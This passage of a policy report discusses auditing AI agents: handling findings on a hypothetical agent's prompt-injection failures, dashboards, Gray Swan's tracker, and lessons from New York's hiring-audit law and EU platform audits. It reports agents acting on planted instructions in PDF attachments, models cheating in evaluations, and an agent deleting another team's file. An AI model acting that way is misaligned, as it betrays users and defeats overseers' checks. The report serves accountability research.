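An audit office could require evidence for each correction and publish the figures from before and after it. If Porter's company proved that the auditor misread three of the 12 failures, the remaining nine in 500 would make the test inconclusive instead of adverse. But before changing the figure, the auditor should regrade the 488 passes by the same standard, because the company has no reason to point out failures that the auditor missed.

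The audit office needs a timetable for publishing weaknesses that have not been fixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, or seven days if criminals are already using it. The audit office could publish Porter's 2.4% failure rate at once but wait to disclose that most of the successful attacks arrived in PDF attachments. It should also privately warn the makers of similar agents, since the same files may work on those agents.

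A flaw in an AI agent may have no definite fix, whereas a flaw in ordinary software usually does. Engineers can block nine hostile files, but a tenth with different wording may still work, so Porter's company might not have a complete fix after 90 days. At that point the office should name the type of attack and tell users how to protect themselves, for example by stopping Porter from opening attachments, but it should not publish the files.

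### A dashboard entry

Few customers will read a full audit report. A public dashboard could give the main facts about each claim in a form that people can compare and software can read. The entry for Porter's claim about planted instructions might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | Porter 7.3, default settings, both models in use |
| Test dates | 14 to 25 June 2027 |
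| Claim | Acts on at most 1% of planted instructions |
| Number of tests | 500 different attacks |
| Failure rate | 2.4% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 4.2%) |
| Conclusion | Adverse, AAL-2 |
| Who paid | The audit office, from an industry levy |
| Open findings | One, reported to the company on 28 June and not yet fixed |
| Expiry | Stands until a retest |

The dashboard has to show the number of tests beside each failure rate, because an agent with no failures in 50 tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%.

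The dashboard should also list the untested claims. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 sets of AI safety tests. It recommends mapping what such tests can and cannot measure, and using sounder measures of probability.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The closest existing thing to such a dashboard is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which is run by the AI security company Gray Swan and went online on 1 December 2026. It has 17 sets of tests and reports on 78 models. One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

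The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
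| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom models is far too wide to be chance, so Gemini 3.8 Flash does cheat much more than GPT-6.2 Astra in these scenarios. Smaller gaps are less certain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon's score is just above that range, but it has a margin of error too.

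Repeated runs of one scenario tend to agree. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never cheats in each scenario, 25 scenarios would leave a margin of about 19 percentage points around Gemini 3.8 Flash's score. Grok 4.7 scored 12 points lower, which is within that margin, so it might not be any better.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the same behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of its evaluations of what models can do. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model on hacking tasks, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. A ranking would put GPT-5.5 ahead, but even if all the runs were independent, the gap would be small compared with what chance produces:

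z = (0.141 − 0.114) ÷ √(0.1275 × 0.8725 × (1/475 + 1/475)) ≈ 1.25

Two equally honest models would differ by this much by chance about one time in five. A dashboard could avoid presenting such differences as real by sorting agents into broad bands, or by listing them alphabetically and marking only the differences the tests can support.

Cheating rates also depend on how testers look for cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, used software to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case. It warns that its figures include only cases the software detected, and that the software may have missed some.

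The tracker leaves out much that a customer would want to know. Gray Swan tested models in its own environments, not Muse or Dots with their filters and approval steps. The average gives a harmless shortcut the same weight as deleting a colleague's file. A low score also doesn't imply a low score on other risks. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against planted instructions, while attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time, apparently with 15 attempts allowed.

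Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more sets of tests. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers findings they can cite in the documents they publish with a model. The company also sells businesses software to protect their agents, and alarming scores could help it find customers.

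Gray Swan also has a personal tie to OpenAI, whose models took the top four places in the cheating test. Datadog's *Zico Kolter*, a conference biography, lists Kolter as a co-founder of Gray Swan and as chair of the safety and security committee on OpenAI's board. This is not evidence of favouritism, and OpenAI disclosed Kolter's role at Gray Swan when he joined its board. But every entry should state the connection in its "who paid" field, so that readers of the scores don't have to look up a biography to learn of it. A team with no such ties should also repeat a sample of the tests.

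### Three older public scores

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the car's software fails or the driver has to take over for safety. The companies decide which takeovers count. Until July 2018, Apple reported almost all of them, at a rate of more than one a mile. It then switched to reporting only "important" ones, and the reported rate fell to one every 2,005 miles.

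For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported one disengagement per 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo's one per 13,219. The difference could easily be luck, because Baidu had only six disengagements in 108,300 miles and would have had about eight at Waymo's rate. Commentators still treated the figures as a ranking, though Waymo itself objected that the measure did not distinguish one company's performance from another's. Cruise reported an even better figure for 2022, nine disengagements in 863,111 miles, but it covered only cars with a test driver, not driverless taxis, which have nobody on board to take over. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits the next year.

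The European Union's database of moderation decisions is far larger. Since September 2023, online platforms have had to file a record each time they remove or restrict a user's content. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A notable share of the data was inconsistent, and X's was the worst. EU law separately requires outside audits of the largest platforms, but the companies fill in the database themselves. A database like this is useful only if someone checks a sample of the entries against the original decisions.

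Los Angeles County began putting letter grades, based on evidence collected by public inspectors, in restaurant windows in 1998. Later research did not support the claim that the grades reduced food poisoning. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie had found in 2003 that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%, and their study became a standard argument for public scores. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and that illness also fell afterwards in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The higher hygiene scores may reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both.

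Grades also create cut-offs. In New York, a restaurant with 13 penalty points gets an A and one with 14 gets a B, and scores bunch at or just below 13. Ho found in 2012 that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its next score.

None of the three gives good evidence that publishing a score makes people safer. But they suggest that an audit office should collect the figures itself, define the events before companies start counting them, and publish a rate with its margin of error instead of a letter grade.

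### Hidden tests or repeatable ones

Companies can train their products to pass a published test. This hardly matters for restaurant inspections, because a kitchen that meets the inspector's checklist is cleaner. It also matters little for Porter's payment tests, since an agent trained on them would mostly learn to ask before it pays. But an agent trained on a published list of planted instructions may learn to ignore only the instructions on that list.

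In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorized the old ones. The leading models scored about the same on both.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. It gets new attacks from public competitions. In one that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and about 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. An audit office could buy or run something similar to keep its attacks up to date.

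Outsiders cannot check whether hidden tests are fair or correctly graded. When Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against planted instructions, the two companies found and corrected grading errors in the test, according to *Gray Swan*, an online summary of the results. The corrections may well have been right, but a developer helped to make them and readers cannot see the test items. Publishing every model's scores before and after the corrections would have let readers judge their effect. A hidden test also becomes less secret with use, because a closed model runs on its developer's computers, which receive every question.

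A reasonable compromise is for the office to write new attacks every six months, use them in secret, and then publish them with the transcripts so that anyone could repeat the tests. Suppose Porter acts on 1% of the attacks in spring and 2% in autumn. Porter may have become worse, or the autumn attacks may be harder to resist. To find out which, the office should keep about a fifth of the spring attacks secret and run them again in autumn. If Porter's result on those has not changed, the new attacks are probably harder.

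A second team should also receive the hidden attacks and rerun a sample before the office publishes anything. The payment tests need much less protection, so the office could publish the method and the types of purchase from the start, and change only the shops, names and prices.

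## Whether required audits change what companies do

An adverse conclusion about Porter helps its users only if the company then fixes the fault. Two laws already require outside audits of algorithms in everyday use, one for hiring software in New York City and the other for the largest online platforms in the European Union. Neither law left a comparison group of similar companies exempt from audits, so the evidence on what the audits changed is indirect.

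### New York's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to score or screen applicants for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8 (40% ÷ 50%). American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a lower ratio and keep using the software.

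For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only software that outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules a human's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could therefore use the same product and only one would need an audit. A missing audit might mean the employer had no such software, had judged its software exempt or had ignored the law, and an outsider could not tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

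Bad results also seem to have stayed private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer that hides a bad result risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day, but posting it may give applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

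For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Results were worse in this larger set, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, but many audits could not support a conclusion either way. In 83% of them, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was missing. Suppose the software in the example above also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, rejecting them all would lower the women's ratio to 0.67, and selecting them all would raise it to 1. Where audits disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 28% if those applicants resembled the rest. A few audits used invented applicants, in some cases with scores from a random number generator.

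The clearest change in behaviour was that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools for New York jobs. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such software elsewhere but not for New York jobs, to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes a similar response. This may protect applicants from a biased tool, or it may leave them facing biased interviewers, who are not audited.

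### What the city missed

The city's consumer protection department enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. By September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service. Applicants seldom learn that software rejected them, and those who suspect it may not reach the right office. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. When his staff called the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

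The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, none of them proved. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither count includes employers that should have published one and did not.

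In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to fully investigate all the potential violations. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it would be unlikely to see any if it waits for complaints. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells the audits the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

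The department may now become more active. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises employers to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them.

### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company chooses and pays the auditor, whose fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor rates compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The company then has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't, and must later publish the audit and its response.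 The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, but a negative opinion brings no automatic penalty.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

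| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |

A single failed obligation generally makes the overall opinion negative, so that figure barely moved even though the individual ratings improved. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The second round included services missing from the first. The percentages also exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion, so an auditor who reached no conclusion instead of a negative one would make the results look better. KPMG is one of the auditors and has an interest in showing progress.

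Companies made some real but modest changes, such as adding contact points and support for more languages, often halfway through the audit year. No service received a negative opinion in 2025 on the rules for recommender systems, which choose what users see. However, 43% of the reports were negative on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision.

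It is hard to credit the auditors with all of this, because the Commission was also issuing guidelines and opening investigations. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies in the third round compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission had published in July 2025. Snapchat added new risks to its assessment, including the recruitment of children into crime. Some companies had not published their third-round reports by 1 December 2026.

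### How X replaced its auditor

The most important duties in the Act concern "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. Platforms must assess these risks each year and reduce them. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it could seriously affect these risks. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether the paperwork existed. For example, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to assess new features, but did not say whether any particular feature should have been assessed.

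Auditors were most reluctant to judge platforms that the Commission was investigating. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG advised auditors to withhold many conclusions on the obligations under investigation, because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert suspects that auditors also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

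FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored this advice. It gave X negative opinions on systemic risk, partly because X had not properly examined how its recommender system and advertising affected those risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation. It then hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the industry group and reached no conclusion on the matters under investigation. The Act allowed all of this, and a company selling an AI agent could do the same under any scheme that lets it choose its auditor.

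FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 rated it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI thus gave two of the bluntest opinions under the Act, and neither persuaded the company concerned.

### How the Commission used the reports

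*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Commission and national regulators reviewed the first round of risk assessments and audits to list the most common risks. The audits have been less visible in the Commission's penalties. When it fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, it relied on its own findings.

The companies' own risk assessments have proved more useful as evidence. Sarah K (2026) describes two cases in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million after finding that its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine Temu's own service. In preliminary findings against Meta, the Commission called the company's assessment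 of under-13s on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". Temu had published no audit report by December 2025, when KPMG made its count, so the Commission could build a case on a company's documents even without a published audit report.

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. *Explaining VLOSE* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has 159 million users in the EU. OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. A first audit report is therefore unlikely before late 2027. It will cover the duties of a search engine and may include little about whether Dots, which OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT, asks before it buys something.

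### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose Porter's company could save $20 million by not building a program that blocks unapproved payments. An audit office examines half of all companies, and an audit catches this fault 40% of the time. The chance of getting caught is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If F is the penalty, skipping the safeguard costs more than it saves only when:

0.2 × F > $20 million, so F > $100 million

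A $50 million fine has an expected cost of $10 million, half of what the company saved. The table shows how the threshold changes with more or better audits.

| Companies audited | Audits that catch the fault | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | $100 million |
| 100% | 40% | $50 million |
| 50% | 80% | $50 million |
| 100% | 80% | $25 million |

If a company that is caught must also build the safeguard, it loses the $20 million it saved, and the threshold in the first row falls from $100 million to $80 million. If instead only half of the faults that auditors catch lead to a penalty, the threshold doubles from $100 million to $200 million.

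Most of the American penalties are far too small by this measure. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. At a 20% chance of getting caught, that would deter a company only if the violation saved it less than $200,000. In New York, a fine of $1,500 every day for a year comes to $547,500. If the city caught one violation in 17, as its record on the 32 companies loosely suggests, the expected fine would be about $32,000. The EU can fine a company up to 6% of its turnover, which is more than $100 million for any company with a turnover above about $1.7 billion. The Commission has used this power to fine AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods.

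The calculation assumes that managers know the odds and care only about money. Many engineers would build the safeguard anyway, and managers may fear a scandal more than a fine. But the calculation broadly fits the Gujarat trial, where the factories that cleaned up were those with the most to fear from the regulator. It also supports improving audits rather than continually raising fines, because companies can pay only so much. If a start-up has $30 million in the bank, raising the fine from $30 million to $100 million will not deter it further, but a higher chance of detection will.

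### Remedies other than fines

Some schemes, including the White House accord, have no fines, but the $100 million could be any loss that follows from a bad result.

Suspending service is the most powerful alternative to fines. If each of Porter's 2 million users paid $20 a month, the company would take in $480 million a year and would lose $100 million in revenue after 76 days of complete suspension. Few fines have worked as quickly as the Italian data protection authority's order of March 2023. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy after the order and restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check for new users.

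A full suspension also harms people who depend on the agent, so regulators hesitate to order one. An audit office could recommend a narrower suspension. If Porter made bank transfers without approval, the regulator could order the company to switch off transfers until Porter passed a retest. Users would keep their calendar and email, and the company would lose money each day it delayed the fix.

Even without a regulator, a government or a large employer can put pressure on companies by refusing to buy an agent with an unresolved adverse finding, and can write this condition into its contracts. This would affect Dots, which OpenAI sells to organisations, more than a product bought mainly by individuals. Insurers can also apply pressure, though mainly to companies too small to bear their own losses.

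Lawsuits could have a larger effect, because an audit report shows what the company knew. If the audit office published its adverse conclusion on planted instructions in July and a criminal used them to empty a user's account in October, the company could hardly argue that it was unaware of the weakness. Connecticut has moved towards relying on liability in hiring. Its new law, most of which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's but does not require an audit (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Instead, courts may consider whether an employer tested its software for bias, and it cannot defend itself by blaming the software.

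New York's experience shows the danger of relying on companies to publish their own audits when the results could be used against them in court, since employers could keep the audits private. An audit office should therefore publish the results itself. A legislature could also reduce the damages for faults that a company fixes by an agreed date, which would give managers less reason to obstruct the auditor.

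Reputation is the weakest substitute. More than a fifth of Porter's subscribers would have to leave for a year to cost the company $100 million. They would need to see the audit result before they could leave over it, and the students in New York often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages.

For Porter, the regulator should start by setting a date for the repair and a retest. If the agent failed again, the regulator could suspend the affected feature and then impose a fine at least as large as what the company had saved. Announcing these steps in advance would make them harder to bargain away.

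### False comfort

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In New York, one software seller wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was free of "any biases", though the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor there declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor that recorded a failure.

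Nobody seems to have measured whether such statements reassured anyone. Probably few applicants read them. Lawmakers and journalists are more likely to have been misled, since some early news reports said the law required companies to prove that their software was free of bias.

Defenders reply that even a poor audit creates records and duties. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential violations because the companies had published something to check. X had to state publicly that it was rejecting its auditor's advice. In the EU, Temu's poor risk assessment became the basis for a large fine.

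So far, the evidence favours the critics. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under New York's law when they published in 2025, and the Comptroller later found that such actions had been rare. The reply to the critics is stronger in Europe, but the records that led to penalties there were mainly ones the companies had to write themselves, and the Commission had the staff and legal power to investigate them. An auditor's favourable opinion added little. A legislature that can afford only weak audits of AI agents would do better to spend the money on required records, such as a log of every payment and its approval, and on a regulator able to use them.
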